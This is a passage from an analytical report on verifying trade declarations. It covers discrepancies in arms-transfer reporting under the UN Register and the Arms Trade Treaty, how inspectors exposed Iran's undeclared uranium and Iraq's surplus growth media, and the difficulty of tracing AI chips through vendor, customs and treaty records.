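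Other entries do not belong in the Register. In the British report for 2014, only two of 35 export entries were significant transfers to military users. Most of the others were old ships for scrapping, or aircraft and vehicles from the 1940s and 1950s for museums and collectors. Ireland listed six machine guns under battle tanks. For 2017, about a quarter of all entries were plainly wrong or covered items that were outside the seven categories or not for military use. Wezeman could exclude most of the British museum pieces because the government had labelled them, but some Central European states had been less clear about weapons they sent abroad for overhaul or destruction.

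Sometimes both governments leave out the same transfer. Russia's delivery of at least four T-72B3 tanks to Belarus was publicly announced in mid-2017, and Belarus used them in an exercise a few months later. Both countries reported to the Register for that year, but neither listed the tanks. The United States and India both omitted five P-8I patrol aircraft that India received in 2014. Comparing the two governments' reports could not have revealed either transfer, and researchers noticed the omissions only because they had a third source, such as news reports or company statements. Wezeman thinks the causes could include clerical mistakes or an agreement between the two governments to say nothing.

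Neither SIPRI study counts how many discrepancies each cause produced. The examples show that honest differences are common, but not what share of the 61 unmatched export lines they explain.

### The Arms Trade Treaty

The Arms Trade Treaty, in force since December 2014, requires its members to file similar reports every year, covering imports and exports of small arms and of weapons in the Register's seven categories. The treaty had 118 members in August 2026, but many of the largest arms importers had not joined.

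A legal duty has not produced complete reporting. Nijs (2026), in *Status of Reporting*, a presentation by the treaty's secretariat, gives these figures for both systems as of late August 2026:

| Year of trade | Treaty reports received | Treaty reports due | Treaty reporting rate | Register reports | Share of UN members |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 80 | 110 | 73% | 65 | 34% |
| 2022 | 80 | 110 | 73% | 79 | 41% |
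| 2023 | 81 | 112 | 72% | 72 | 37% |
| 2024 | 78 | 113 | 69% | 76 | 39% |
| 2025 | 70 | 115 | 61% | 72 | 37% |

The rates for 2025 will probably rise, because many governments file late. The treaty's rate for 2024 was 64 percent at the same stage a year earlier and has since reached 69 percent.

The long-term fall in the reporting rate, from 87 percent for 2015, is mostly due to new members. According to the ATT Working Group on Transparency and Reporting's *Chair's Report to CSP12* (2026), many states that joined later have no established system for controlling arms transfers. A government cannot report transfers it does not know about. As of March 2026, the overall rate for 2024 was 68 percent, but it was 83 percent among the 61 states that had owed a report for 2015.

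Members can also choose to share their reports only with other members, and 30 percent of the reports for 2025 are not public. Other members can still compare these reports, but researchers cannot. Some of the information is available through the Register. *Ten Years of ATT Reporting*, a Stimson Center study (Stohl and Bramlett 2025), found that, for 2024, ten states restricted their treaty reports but reported publicly to the Register. China was one of them, and its Register report listed exports of major weapons.

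There seems to be no published match rate for the Arms Trade Treaty (ATT). Stohl and Bramlett reviewed export and import reports without pairing them. The ATT Monitor, a research project that tracks compliance with the treaty, counted 500,000 major weapons exported in the public reports for 2024 but only 30,000 imported, according to the transcript of the United Nations' *Launch of the 2026 Arms Trade Treaty Monitor report* (2026). Its researcher said the gap exists because many large importers are not in the treaty. The two totals therefore mostly reflect who reported, not how often two reports of the same transfer agree.

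Matching the treaty's reports would be difficult anyway, because members may report either the transfers they authorized or the transfers that took place. Of the 22 states that publicly reported exports of major weapons for 2024, 12 reported actual transfers, four reported authorizations, three mixed the two, and three did not say. Of the 23 that reported imports, 16 reported actual transfers. If each exporter were equally likely to trade with each importer, both states would clearly have reported actual transfers in only about 38 percent of pairs. In the rest, an exporter that licensed 40 vehicles but delivered ten could report 40, while the importer correctly reported ten.

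Members may also give the value of a transfer instead of the number of weapons, or omit information for commercial or security reasons. At least five states withheld details of their 2024 exports to Ukraine. The ATT Monitor calls a report "meaningfully transparent" if it is public, separates types of weapons, names trading partners, distinguishes authorized from actual transfers, and gives numbers or values. An outsider would need most of this information to match two reports. Only 26 members met the standard for 2024, the fewest since the treaty took effect.

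The Czech Republic left its imports from other European Union members out of its 2024 report, explaining that those countries' export reports already contained the information. This avoids duplicate work, but it leaves only one report of each transfer, as sharing import records did for the United States and Canada.

### One report for two systems

Reporting to the Register has recovered since 2022, when UNIDIR warned that it might reach its lowest level in 30 years. Only 40 states had reported for 2021 by the end of that August, though late reports have since raised the total to 65. The recovery has not been steady, as UNODA counted 74 submissions in 2023 but 65 in 2024.

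Much of the improvement seems to come from the treaty. Since 2022, members have been able to tick a box that lets the treaty's secretariat pass their report to the Register. For 2025, 41 of the 70 states that reported to the treaty ticked it. The latest UN expert group, which reported in July 2025, found that a sizeable proportion of Register submissions for 2021–2023 had arrived this way, as Stohl and Bramlett note. The group also found that the arrangement had affected reporting from regions that submitted few reports in the 2010s, particularly Africa, and Latin America and the Caribbean.

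This makes more importers' reports public, so outsiders can compare more transfers. But a state's treaty report and Register report may agree because they are the same document, so they don't count as two independent reports.

### What the public reports are good for

The Register's low match rate makes it a poor tool for proving that a country has reported all its imports. It still gives outsiders official figures that they can check, sometimes including ones that nobody had published before. France's report for 2017 listed more than 600 armored vehicles sent to nine countries. Researchers already knew about many of the agreements, but not all of the numbers.

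The 153 export lines to states that filed no report often gave more detail than other sources on how many arms those states had bought.

Publication also lets people outside government investigate. In 2008, pirates seized a ship carrying weapons from Ukraine to Kenya, shortly after Ukraine had reported delivering tanks, artillery and small arms to Kenya in 2007. Journalists and arms specialists found that at least some of the weapons sent to Kenya had gone on to South Sudan. Holtom and colleagues write that governments used Ukraine's report in confidential talks and that the public could use it to debate Kenya's role.

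A matching report from Kenya would not have exposed the diversion, because both governments could have reported the delivery truthfully. The investigators had to find out where the tanks went next.

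## Iran and Iraq: undeclared imports exposed with supplier information

Inspectors who doubted Iran's and Iraq's declarations asked foreign suppliers what they had sold to each country. After the IAEA had repeatedly questioned the supplier, Iran admitted in 2003 that it had imported about 1.8 tonnes of natural uranium from China in 1991. Iraq admitted in 1995 that it had had a biological weapons program, a few months after UN inspectors showed that its hospitals could not have needed the 39 tonnes of bacterial growth media it had bought. Both investigations went much further than comparing an exporter's report with an importer's, and in Iran's case there were apparently no reports to compare.

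### Uranium that neither side reported

Iran's safeguards agreement, in force since 1974, required it to report every import of uranium pure enough to enrich or make into fuel. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT safeguards agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2003), a June 6 report to the agency's board, lists three such materials that Iran received in 1991 and did not report. The IAEA's November report of the same name gives their exact weights, which total 1,808.5 kg.

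The June report does not name the supplier, but the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Failed to Disclose Its Atomic Steps, Agency Says* identifies it as China. China had apparently not reported the shipment either, since it confirmed the transfer only after repeated enquiries. It may not have had to, because the uranium may have left before November 1991, when China promised to report its nuclear exports under INFCIRC/207. The IAEA does not give the month of the shipment.

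The June report calls China's confirmation recent but gives no date, and it does not explain what first led the agency to ask. By early 2003 the IAEA had other reasons for suspicion, because news reports in August 2002 had described secret nuclear sites at Natanz and Arak. During a visit by the agency's head on February 21 and 22, Iran declared two enrichment plants under construction at Natanz and, when asked about the transfers, acknowledged receiving the uranium. It confirmed this in a letter of February 26 and filed the missing import report on April 15. The report was more than 11 years late, since it would have been due by January 30, 1992, even if the uranium had arrived on the last day of 1991.

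Iran argued that it had not needed to report the import because the total was below one effective kilogram, which for natural uranium is ten tonnes. The three materials were below that threshold, since they contained about 1.3 tonnes of uranium, or 0.13 effective kilograms. But as the IAEA replied, the threshold applies only to advance notice, and the ordinary report is due whatever the quantity. In a statement to the board that June, Iran (2003) attributed the dispute to subtle differences in how the two sides read the agreement. An honest misreading could explain the missing import report, but not the false accounts Iran later gave of what it had done with the uranium.

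### Weighing the cylinders

More than half of the material was uranium hexafluoride, the compound that centrifuges enrich. Iran told the IAEA that it had not processed any of it. In March 2003, inspectors noticed that one of the three cylinders was lighter than Iran had declared. Iran said that 1.9 kg had escaped through leaking valves on the two small cylinders. According to the IAEA's August report, Iran also suggested that the material had evaporated in a store where summer temperatures reached 55°C.

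The missing amount was only 0.2 percent of the uranium hexafluoride, but the agency had reasons to doubt the explanation. Its centrifuge experts had concluded that Iran could not have developed the machines at Natanz without testing them with uranium hexafluoride. Inspectors had also found particles of enriched uranium at Natanz that did not match anything in Iran's declarations. Samples they took in August at a Kalaye Electric Company workshop in Tehran also contained enriched uranium particles.

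On September 12 the board gave Iran until the end of October to correct its failures. In a letter dated October 21, Iran admitted that it had tested centrifuges with imported uranium hexafluoride at the workshop. Its officials then told the agency's experts that the tests had used the missing 1.9 kg.

| Material imported in 1991 | Quantity | Iran's account in early 2003 | What emerged by November 2003 |
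|---|---|---|---|
| Uranium hexafluoride | 1,005 kg | Iran had not processed any, and 1.9 kg had leaked | Iran had used the 1.9 kg to test centrifuges |
| Uranium tetrafluoride | 402 kg | Iran had made most of it into uranium metal | Iran had made 376.6 kg into metal, and had turned 9.4 kg that it had declared as a processing loss into uranium hexafluoride |
| Uranium dioxide | 401.5 kg | Iran had used some to test purification and to make medical and industrial isotopes | Iran had also made 2.7 kg into uranium tetrafluoride, a step it had denied testing |

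The purpose of the uranium metal was also unclear, because none of Iran's existing or planned reactors needed it as fuel. Iran first said that it could serve as radiation shielding, then admitted in October that it had also wanted metal for a program to enrich uranium with lasers.

China's confirmation established that the uranium had reached Iran, but not what Iran had done with it. The inspectors worked that out by weighing material, taking samples and relying on the judgment of experts in centrifuge development. They could not check some of the waste because Iran had disposed of it near Qom.

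Transit matching would never have found this import, since the IAEA had no entry from either side. But China was still able to confirm the transfer more than a decade later. An inspectorate can therefore learn about some unreported transfers by questioning suppliers about past sales as well as receiving their routine reports, though it may have to ask more than once. If China had reported the shipment at the time, the IAEA would have had an export report with no matching import report by early 1992, and could have questioned Iran then, years before the centrifuge tests.

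### Iraq's 39 tonnes of growth media

After the 1991 Gulf War, the Security Council created the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) to oversee the elimination of Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and longer-range missiles. Iraq told UNSCOM that it had never had a biological weapons program, only some basic military research by ten people, who had written ten papers.

Growth media are the nutrients on which laboratories grow bacteria. Hospitals use small amounts to identify infections, while a weapons program needs them in bulk. UNSCOM's findings appeared in the United Nations' *Report of the Secretary-General on the status of the implementation* (1995), dated April 10. An Iraqi state import office had bought nearly 39 tonnes of growth media in 1988, and inspectors had located about 22 tonnes of it, still in storage:

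**39 tonnes imported − 22 tonnes found = 17 tonnes unaccounted for**

Iraq claimed it had bought the media for hospitals and ordered far too much by mistake. But by its own figures, its hospitals together used less than 200 kg a year, so the purchase would have lasted them almost two centuries. The manufacturer guaranteed the media for only four or five years, in which time the hospitals would have used no more than a tonne. Even if everything they used from 1987 to 1994 had come from this purchase, more than 15 tonnes would still have been missing.

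UNSCOM's argument did not need an exact import figure. If Iraq had bought only 30 tonnes, the missing 8 tonnes would still have been enough for 40 years of hospital use. The import figure was uncertain because UNSCOM also had information about purchases in 1989 and 1990 that the balance did not include. Those purchases may be why The Trench's *Biological weapon monitoring in Iraq* puts the missing amount at about 20 tonnes.

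The packaging was also wrong for hospitals. Growth media spoil quickly once opened, so hospitals normally receive packages of 0.1 to 1 kg, but Iraq had bought drums of 25 to 100 kg. The media were suitable for producing anthrax and botulinum toxin and did not include the types that hospitals use most. The Ministry of Health kept buying small packages through its own import office. It ordered a few kilograms of two media only months after the other office had bought 2.25 tonnes of the same media.

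Iraq said it had sent the missing 17 tonnes to hospitals in 1989 and that rioters had destroyed all of it, along with the records, after the Gulf War. By this account, no drums had gone to regions without riots, such as Baghdad. Iraq also never resupplied the hospitals that had supposedly lost their stock, although it still had plenty in storage. It presented documents to prove some of the deliveries but later admitted that it had "recreated" the documents.

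### What the suppliers contributed

The material balance seems to have come from a review in autumn 1994. According to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), UNSCOM went through everything it had learned from inspections, talks with Iraq and contacts with other governments, and tried to account for the media and equipment Iraq had acquired. The April report does not show how much of the 39-tonne figure came from supplier information and how much from what Iraq acknowledged.

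The suppliers' role is clearer for other purchases. UNSCOM had information that Iraq had tried to order strains of anthrax known to be suitable for weapons. Iraq denied it, but the company it had approached confirmed the attempt. Another potential supplier reported an order for an elaborate air filtration system for the laboratory building at Al Hakam, a plant that Iraq claimed made animal feed. Iraq denied this order too, and when UNSCOM asked for the ventilation plan, Iraq said it had lost that page.

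Ordinary trade reports would not have included the anthrax order, because they record only transfers, and the supplier's evidence was of an attempted purchase. A company that refuses a suspicious order may know more about the buyer's intentions than customs records show.

Suppliers can also have false information. When Iraq bought a fermenter (a tank for growing microorganisms) for Al Hakam, it certified to the seller that another organization would use it at a different site. If the exporting government had reported the sale exactly as its files recorded it, it would have named the wrong site.

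Supplier information sometimes supported Iraq's account. UNSCOM asked many governments about Iraq's missile purchases, and most of the answers agreed with Iraq's later declarations. UNSCOM also received many reports that Iraq had bought Scud missiles from additional countries, and concluded that none of them was true.

### From the missing media to an admission

UNSCOM concluded in April 1995 that there was a high risk that Iraq had bought the media and other items for biological weapons and had used some of them. On July 1, Iraq admitted that it had run an offensive program and produced large quantities of two biological agents, but it denied having put any agent into weapons.

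UNSCOM's *Chronology of Main Events* attributes the admission to the commission's investigations and irrefutable evidence. Iraq also had a political motive. Its deputy prime minister, Tariq Aziz, had indicated in May that Iraq would address the biological question in late June if an easing of sanctions looked likely. The two explanations are compatible, since the unexplained media were among the main obstacles to a favorable report from UNSCOM.

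Iraq's first admission was incomplete. According to the United Nations' next report on the plan, published in October, Iraq drafted a new declaration in July with figures for the agent it had produced and the media it had consumed. UNSCOM strongly suspected that Iraq had adjusted these figures to make the missing media appear accounted for. Iraq knew by then which quantity the inspectors were looking for, so figures that added up would have been weak evidence that the declaration was true.

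On August 7, Hussein Kamel, a general who had run Iraq's weapons programs for long periods, left for Jordan. Ten days later Iraq withdrew its latest declaration and admitted filling 166 bombs and 25 missile warheads with biological agents. It later declared producing at least 19,000 liters of concentrated botulinum toxin, 8,500 liters of anthrax and 2,200 liters of aflatoxin, a poison from a fungus. UNSCOM also obtained a large cache of documents on August 20.

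The growth media therefore helped force Iraq to admit that it had a program, but the evidence that it had filled weapons came out only after the general left. UNSCOM still did not think Iraq had given a full account.

### Hiding goods in the losses

Even when inspectors know what a country imported, the country can hide some of it by overstating its losses. Iran did this by blaming leaking valves, and Iraq by blaming riots. The same reports contain other examples.

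Iran imported 50 kg of depleted uranium dioxide in 1977, and the IAEA knew about the import. In 1998 Iran declared that it had lost 13.1 kg of this material during experiments. In 2003 it admitted that it had put about 7 kg of the supposedly lost material into a research reactor and had separated a small amount of plutonium from part of it. The supplier's and Iran's reports of the import could have matched perfectly without revealing any of this. The IAEA's first clue that the declared losses were false was a sample containing depleted uranium where Iran had declared none.

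Iraq did something similar with missiles. In April 1995 UNSCOM reported that it had accounted for all 819 Scud missiles that Iraq had imported. By October it had learned that one entry in this balanced account was false, because Iraq had destroyed only 83 of the 89 missiles it claimed to have destroyed on its own in 1991. Iraq had inflated the number to conceal that it was making its own engines for such missiles.

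In another case, Iraq claimed that wartime bombing had destroyed four container-filling machines that could also fill weapons with bacteria. It had no scrap to show, and it had previously declared that no equipment at the site had been destroyed. Inspectors calculating a country's stock can use supplier records to establish what it imported, but they need separate evidence for anything subtracted from that total. If a country claimed to have scrapped 5,000 AI chips, for example, inspectors would want to see the remains.

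### Two notifications for each sale

UNSCOM had to reconstruct Iraq's purchases years later. For future purchases, the Security Council wanted a system that would produce two reports from the start. According to *Council approves export/import monitoring mechanism* (1996), the Council asked for this system in October 1991 and approved it unanimously on March 27, 1996.

The UN Security Council's *Resolution 1051* covered dual-use goods and technologies that could help Iraq make nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or longer-range missiles. Any state whose companies intended to sell Iraq a listed item had to notify a joint unit of UNSCOM and the IAEA, and Iraq had to notify the same unit separately. States also had to pass on any information they or their companies had about attempts to evade the system.

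UNSCOM replaced the general descriptions in its lists with more precise ones so that exporters would know exactly which goods to report. According to the United Nations (1995), customs officials could not tell from the general descriptions which items the rules covered. UNSCOM and the IAEA then issued a two-volume handbook with the procedures and forms.

Inspections would give the joint unit evidence beyond the two notifications. UNSCOM planned to inspect listed goods and their paperwork on arrival in Iraq, and to tag equipment at the site where the buyer would use it. Its inspectors could also make unannounced visits to border crossings or anywhere else they expected to find undeclared goods.

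Suppose a company in country A intended to sell a fermenter to an Iraqi vaccine plant. The notifications could lead to several results:

| A notifies | Iraq notifies | What the inspectors could do |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Check the fermenter on arrival, tag it and revisit it at the vaccine plant |
| Yes | No | Ask Iraq about it and look for it at the border or the plant |
| No | Yes | Ask A why it had not reported the sale |
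| No | No | Find the fermenter only through a tip or an inspection |

This design avoided several weaknesses of export reports under the Additional Protocol. Both sides had to report every sale, and the exporter's notice came before the goods left rather than months later. The inspectors could also follow the goods to the user, which would have helped them catch a false certificate like the one for Al Hakam.

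UNSCOM's studies suggested that Iraq would receive no more than 2,000 shipments of dual-use goods in a normal year, which would produce about 4,000 notifications if Iraq and the exporters both reported every shipment. Experts could read all of them, which would be impossible for the 500,000 nuclear transfers that states report to the IAEA each year.

The mechanism was never tested in normal trade, so it is hard to judge how well it would have worked there. UNSCOM had designed it for use after the Security Council eased its general sanctions on Iraq, but those sanctions remained in force until 2003. Until then, the mechanism applied only to listed goods that the UN let through as exceptions. UN inspectors left Iraq in December 1998, and UNMOVIC, UNSCOM's successor, did not resume inspections until November 27, 2002. In the meantime, the joint unit could still receive notifications, but nobody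 could check the goods in Iraq. The full system, with both notifications and inspectors, therefore lasted less than three years.

One weakness of the design was that a sale could fall through after the exporter had notified it. The joint unit would then have to establish whether the goods had really stayed in the exporting country. The design also depended on exporting governments to cooperate, and UNSCOM's experience with them was mixed. In January 1999, several governments had still not answered questions UNSCOM needed to settle to verify Iraq's foreign purchases (United Nations, 1999).

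### Why the investigators got further than routine matching

Investigators in both countries knew what to look for. The IAEA asked about particular transfers to Iran, and in Iraq UNSCOM concentrated on a few types of goods that a biological weapons program would need. By contrast, staff who match routine reports start with thousands of discrepancies, most of which probably have ordinary explanations.

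Inspectors also had access to the goods, so the IAEA could weigh a cylinder and UNSCOM could look at the size of a drum. These checks mattered because they were hard for Iran and Iraq to prepare for. A government that files a false declaration may not think to replace the gas missing from a cylinder or repackage 22 tonnes of growth media. The OPCW's staff, by contrast, normally have only the declared totals.

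Iran and Iraq were also under heavy pressure to answer. Iran faced a deadline from the IAEA's board, and Iraq's economy was suffering under sanctions that the Security Council would not lift without UNSCOM's assurances. Even so, each gave several false answers first. A state that receives a routine letter about a discrepancy is under far less pressure.

Few inspectorates have the resources to investigate every discrepancy this way. UNSCOM expected to have spent $100 million by the end of 1995, not counting the staff, aircraft and equipment that governments lent it. Its biological monitoring team alone made more than 150 visits in about six months. All of this was for one country, whereas the chemical discrepancies for 2023 involved 89. Routine matching can help an inspectorate choose the few cases worth this effort, though it would not have identified Iran's.

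### The cases nobody knows about

These two cases are well known because the concealment failed. Suppose 20 countries each hid an import, and supplier information helped inspectors expose two of them. The detection rate would be 10 percent, but anyone studying the known cases would find two successes and no failures. Iran and Iraq therefore show that supplier information can expose a hidden import, but not how often it does.

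Later disclosures show some of what the inspectors had missed. In October 2003, Iran revealed that it had also imported 50 kg of uranium metal about ten years earlier and had used 30 kg of it in laser enrichment experiments. The IAEA mentions no warning from the supplier in its account. In Iraq, the documents UNSCOM obtained in August 1995 showed at least $100 million of undeclared purchases by the country's main chemical weapons establishment. Inspectors had been working in Iraq for four years by then, with help from many governments.

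Both discoveries came from the countries' own admissions or records, so they partly show what supplier information had missed. They suggest that it missed a lot, even in countries under close scrutiny. It may have missed more, because Iran and Iraq could have kept other purchases out of those admissions and records.

The evidence has a second gap, because suspicions that prove wrong also attract little attention. UNSCOM's rumors of extra Scuds were one example. In another, IAEA inspectors found undeclared depleted uranium in samples from two Iranian facilities, and Iran suggested that some of it had come from shielded containers received from abroad. The agency compared the particles with samples from the countries that had sent the containers and agreed that this was possible. Without a count of such cases, nobody can calculate how often a suspicion based on foreign information is correct.

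## What chip vendors and governments each record

UNSCOM had to ask foreign companies what they had sold to Iraq years earlier. Inspectors counting AI chips could start with better vendor records, because there are few vendors and most of their sales are recent. But those records mostly show who paid for the chips and where the vendor first shipped them, whereas a national declaration would list where the chips are now.

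The value of chips billed to a country can be very different from the value shipped there. In its fiscal year 2025, Nvidia, the largest vendor, billed customers in Singapore $23.7 billion, or 18 percent of its revenue, but goods shipped to Singapore accounted for less than 2 percent of revenue. An inspectorate that checked Singapore's declaration against the billing figure would expect at least nine times as much hardware as had arrived.

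### From the foundry to the data center

Suppose a US cloud company orders 8,000 AI chips for a data center in Japan. A foundry (a factory that makes chips to other companies' designs) in Taiwan produces them, and a nearby plant packages each one with its memory. The cloud company's subsidiary in Singapore pays the vendor. The vendor sends the chips to a Malaysian factory, which builds them into 1,000 servers with eight chips each and ships the servers to Japan.

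| Step | Main records | Who holds them | Country on the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production and packaging | Production logs, delivery notes | Foundry, packaging plant, vendor | Taiwan |
| Sale | Purchase order, invoice | Vendor, buyer | Singapore |
| Shipment to the server factory | Air waybill, customs declarations | Vendor, carrier, customs services of Taiwan and Malaysia | Malaysia |
| Server assembly | Receiving report, inventory log | Server maker | Malaysia |
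| Shipment to the data center | Air waybill, customs declarations | Server maker, carrier, customs services of Malaysia and Japan | Japan |
| Installation | Intake record, list of servers in each rack | Data center operator | Japan |

The vendor has its own records of the first three steps, but it needs somebody else's to know that the chips reached Japan.

Other orders also pass through distributors and resellers. According to Avellar and Grunewald, a few large distributors, such as Ingram Micro and TD Synnex, supply the resellers and rarely sell to end customers. Each resale produces another invoice, which the vendor may never see.

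Avellar and Grunewald propose tracing a random sample of chips through all these documents, from the manufacturer to the final building. They consider tracing every chip unfeasible. Once a foreign company owns the chips, US auditors would need access to its files and perhaps its premises, which may be impractical without an agreement between the two governments.

The foundry's records have a different use, which is to set an upper limit on the number of chips that could exist. If a foundry made a million chips of one model, and the vendor could account for 960,000 sold and 30,000 in stock, inspectors would ask about the other 10,000. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes checking foundries using inspectors, cameras and employee interviews, partly to confirm each plant's claimed capacity. These checks would help find chips that a vendor left out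 of its sales records, but would not show which country had them.

### One chip, four countries

The 8,000 chips could be recorded under any of four countries besides Taiwan, where the foundry made them. The billing address is in Singapore, the vendor ships the chips to Malaysia, the customer has its headquarters in the United States, and the chips are used in Japan. Any of the four would be correct. But if the vendor listed the order under Singapore and Japan declared the chips, an inspectorate would find 8,000 chips missing from Singapore and 8,000 unexplained ones in Japan.

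The headquarters country the vendor records also depends on who places the order. If the cloud company bought finished servers from a Taiwanese server maker, the vendor's customer would be the server maker. The same chips in the same data center would count as a sale to Taiwan instead of the United States.

Inspectors checking a country's stock of AI chips need to know where the chips are used. Even that does not show who is using them, because customers abroad can rent them over the internet.

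### What Nvidia's figures measure

Nvidia has used two of these four bases in its recent annual reports. The fiscal 2025 report divided revenue by billing location. In the third quarter of fiscal 2026, the company switched to the location of customers' headquarters, which it considers a better representation of its revenue, and recalculated earlier years. *Segment Information* in the next annual report therefore gives a second set of figures for the same fiscal 2025 sales.

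| Fiscal 2025 revenue, in billions | By billing location | By headquarters |
|---|---|---|
| United States | $61.3 | $77.5 |
| Singapore | $23.7 | Not listed |
| Taiwan | $20.6 | $23.6 |
| China, including Hong Kong | $17.1 | $25.0 |
| Other | $7.9 | $4.4 |
| Total | $130.5 | $130.5 |

China's figure is 46 percent higher in the second column than in the first, although both columns cover the same sales. At least $7.9 billion of the sales to customers with headquarters in China must have had billing addresses elsewhere. Singapore has no separate line in the second column, so customers with headquarters there accounted for at most the $4.4 billion under "other". At least $19.3 billion of the Singapore billings therefore came from customers with headquarters in the United States, Taiwan or China.

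Neither column shows how much of the hardware is in China, because Chinese companies may run data centers abroad and foreign companies may run them in China. The figures also include gaming hardware and network equipment. Computing products for data centers made up 78 percent of Nvidia's revenue that year, so an analyst would need to know what a country had bought to convert its total into a number of AI chips.

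Much of the hardware listed under Taiwan is for customers elsewhere. Nvidia estimates that 76 percent of its fiscal 2026 data center revenue from customers headquartered in Taiwan was for end customers in the United States and Europe. If nearly all of its $42.3 billion in sales listed under Taiwan were data center products, about $32 billion was for those two regions. Nvidia may not know the end customer for every sale, since it gives this share as an estimate.

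In its report for the quarter ended July 26, 2026, Nvidia (2026) still classifies revenue by the location of its direct customers' headquarters, and warns that the end customer and the shipping location may be elsewhere. Revenue from customers with headquarters in Taiwan rose from $12.0 billion in the previous quarter to $27.0 billion, while the US figure fell from $63.8 billion to $60.1 billion. These figures could have changed because US cloud companies ordered more of their servers through Taiwanese manufacturers, so Taiwan may not have received many more chips.

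Different reporting dates cause a smaller problem. Nvidia's fiscal year ends on the last Sunday in January, which will be January 31 in 2027, while a national declaration might well count the chips held on December 31. Nvidia had revenue of $115.8 billion in its most recent quarter, or almost $9 billion a week. At that rate, it would sell nearly $40 billion of products in the month between the two dates.

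An inspectorate could avoid most of these problems by asking for the vendor's individual shipping records instead of its published totals. Nvidia evidently has such records, since it was able to calculate how little it shipped to Singapore.

TrendForce's *Singapore States Less Than 1% of NVIDIA's Revenue Tied to Physical Shipments* (2025) reports that Tan See Leng, a Singaporean trade minister, put the share of Nvidia's revenue from products physically delivered to Singapore at less than 1 percent. Nvidia's annual report, published a week later, put it at less than 2 percent. The two statements are consistent, but they give upper limits on a share of revenue, not counts of chips, and they are not independent if the minister relied on Nvidia's figures.

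### Customs data as a second source

Customs records come closer to what inspectors need, because they describe goods that crossed a border. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) suggests using them to confirm what investigators learn from financial records, but notes that they are less useful when a country can make key components itself.

The main difficulty is that an AI chip can fall under several tariff codes, depending on whether it is shipped alone, on a board or inside a server. Most countries use the same six-digit codes, which come from the Harmonized System.

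| Code | What it covers | Other goods under the same code |
|---|---|---|
| 8542.31 | Processors and controllers shipped as separate chips | Processors for phones, cars and laptops |
| 8473.30 | Computer parts and accessories, including some boards | Memory modules, computer cases |
| 8471.80 | Other computer units, including some accelerator cards | Ordinary graphics cards |
| 8471.50 | Processing units, including many servers | Servers without AI chips |

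None of the four categories separates AI chips from ordinary goods. A country can add more digits to the codes for its own statistics, but its trading partners may divide the category differently or not at all.

In the example, customs officers in Malaysia would record an import of 8,000 processors and an export of 1,000 processing units. Japan would record an import of 1,000 processing units. The records for each shipment might match, but anyone who followed code 8542.31 alone would conclude that all 8,000 chips had stayed in Malaysia.

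Analysts can try to estimate the number of chips from the value of imports. Suppose Japan records $300 million of imports under 8471.50, and a server with eight AI chips costs $300,000. If all the imports were such servers, they would contain 8,000 chips. If a quarter of the value was ordinary servers, they would contain 6,000. An analyst can use such an estimate to notice a large unexplained flow, but not to check whether a declaration is off by 10 percent.

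Nobody seems to have published a reliable comparison of Taiwan's exports of AI chips with US or Malaysian imports. Comparing trade under the broad codes would mostly test how well the countries' statistics on computers agree. A separate code for AI chips would allow a better comparison if governments kept it up to date and applied it to chips inside servers. But separate codes do not seem to have reduced discrepancies in the chemical trade much, so the improvement may be modest.

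### Proposals for declaring chips

Several authors have proposed treaties under which governments would declare their AI chips, but they rely on vendors' records to different degrees.

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* describes a hypothetical agreement under which each government would notify an international organization of its chips' locations, technical specifications and unique identifiers. Each government would also declare the machines that make such chips. Chips powerful enough for data centers could be kept only in a few types of facility, such as data centers and warehouses, except for a limited time in transit.

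Comparing chip identifiers would be a much stricter check than comparing totals. If a country lost ten chips to smugglers and obtained ten others from an unknown source, its total would still match the vendor's, but comparing identifiers would reveal both the ten missing chips and the ten from the unknown source.

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* similarly suggests registering new chips when they leave the factory and tracking their location afterward. Governments would first have to agree on manufacturing standards. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests that firms document every transfer and period of storage along the supply chain. It also discusses shared export controls, under which exporters would need a license from an international authority to send chips to certain countries. The authority would then have its own record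 before each shipment, but the proposal acknowledges that a country could later decide to break the agreement.

These measures work best for chips that companies have not yet sold. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* also relies on records of past sales. Each government would obtain the previous few years of sales records from chip makers and distributors, and compare the buyers with the clusters that owners have declared. International inspectors would check samples of the records. According to the proposal, this would give some assurance even against secret state projects, because a classified program probably bought its chips through traceable channels at some point.

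Avellar and Grunewald are more pessimistic about tracing chips through chains of resellers, partly because they assume weaker powers. They ask what a US regulator could do within about a year, often without access to foreign companies' records. Under a treaty, by contrast, every participating government could order its own companies to hand over their files.

The first sale should be fairly easy to reconstruct in either case. Two direct customers accounted for 36 percent of Nvidia's revenue in fiscal 2026, so a few companies' files cover much of the trade. The main disagreement is about what happens after that sale. A small reseller may have closed, lost its records or lied about its buyer, so even a chip sold through a traceable channel may be impossible to trace afterwards.

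Sampling can also miss false records. If inspectors pick 200 of 100,000 sales records at random and 1,000 of the records are false, they have an 87 percent chance of picking at least one false record. But if a government hid its purchases in a single large order, the chance of picking that order would be 0.2 percent. Giving large orders a higher chance of selection would help, though a country could then split its purchases into small ones. Inspectors would also have to recognize a false record, which might require a visit to the buyer.

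### What vendors must report now

Under US rules, an exporter or its freight forwarder must file details of a shipment electronically before the goods leave the country. BIS, the Census Bureau and the customs service can read these filings, but the public cannot. The 8,000 chips in the example would never enter the United States, so they would normally not appear in these filings, even though US export controls can apply to chips abroad.

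BIS learns more when a sale needs a license, because the application states the quantity and the end user. The application does not show whether the sale took place. The US government licensed small amounts of the H200, an AI chip, for particular customers in China, but the Chinese government restricted the sales, and Nvidia could not sell all the chips it had licenses for. Counting licenses would therefore overstate exports, as it does for chemicals. One license also required the chips to be inspected in the United States before shipment, so chips made in Taiwan and sold to China would appear in US trade records too.

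Data Center Validated End Users, operators abroad that BIS has approved in advance to receive controlled chips, come closest to declaring their stock. They must keep inventory logs and report to BIS twice a year. Other companies must keep records, but not inventory logs. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that BIS could extend the requirement, which would give inspectors a record of what a site holds to compare with the vendor's record of what the site received.

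Vendors have a weaker duty to follow chips after a sale. Nvidia and the server makers are not liable if a reseller diverts the chips, unless they know that the reseller intends to. They must ask questions if a deal shows warning signs, and they must not deliberately avoid learning the answers. But an honest seller that sees no warning signs has no duty under this rule to find out where the chips are a year later.

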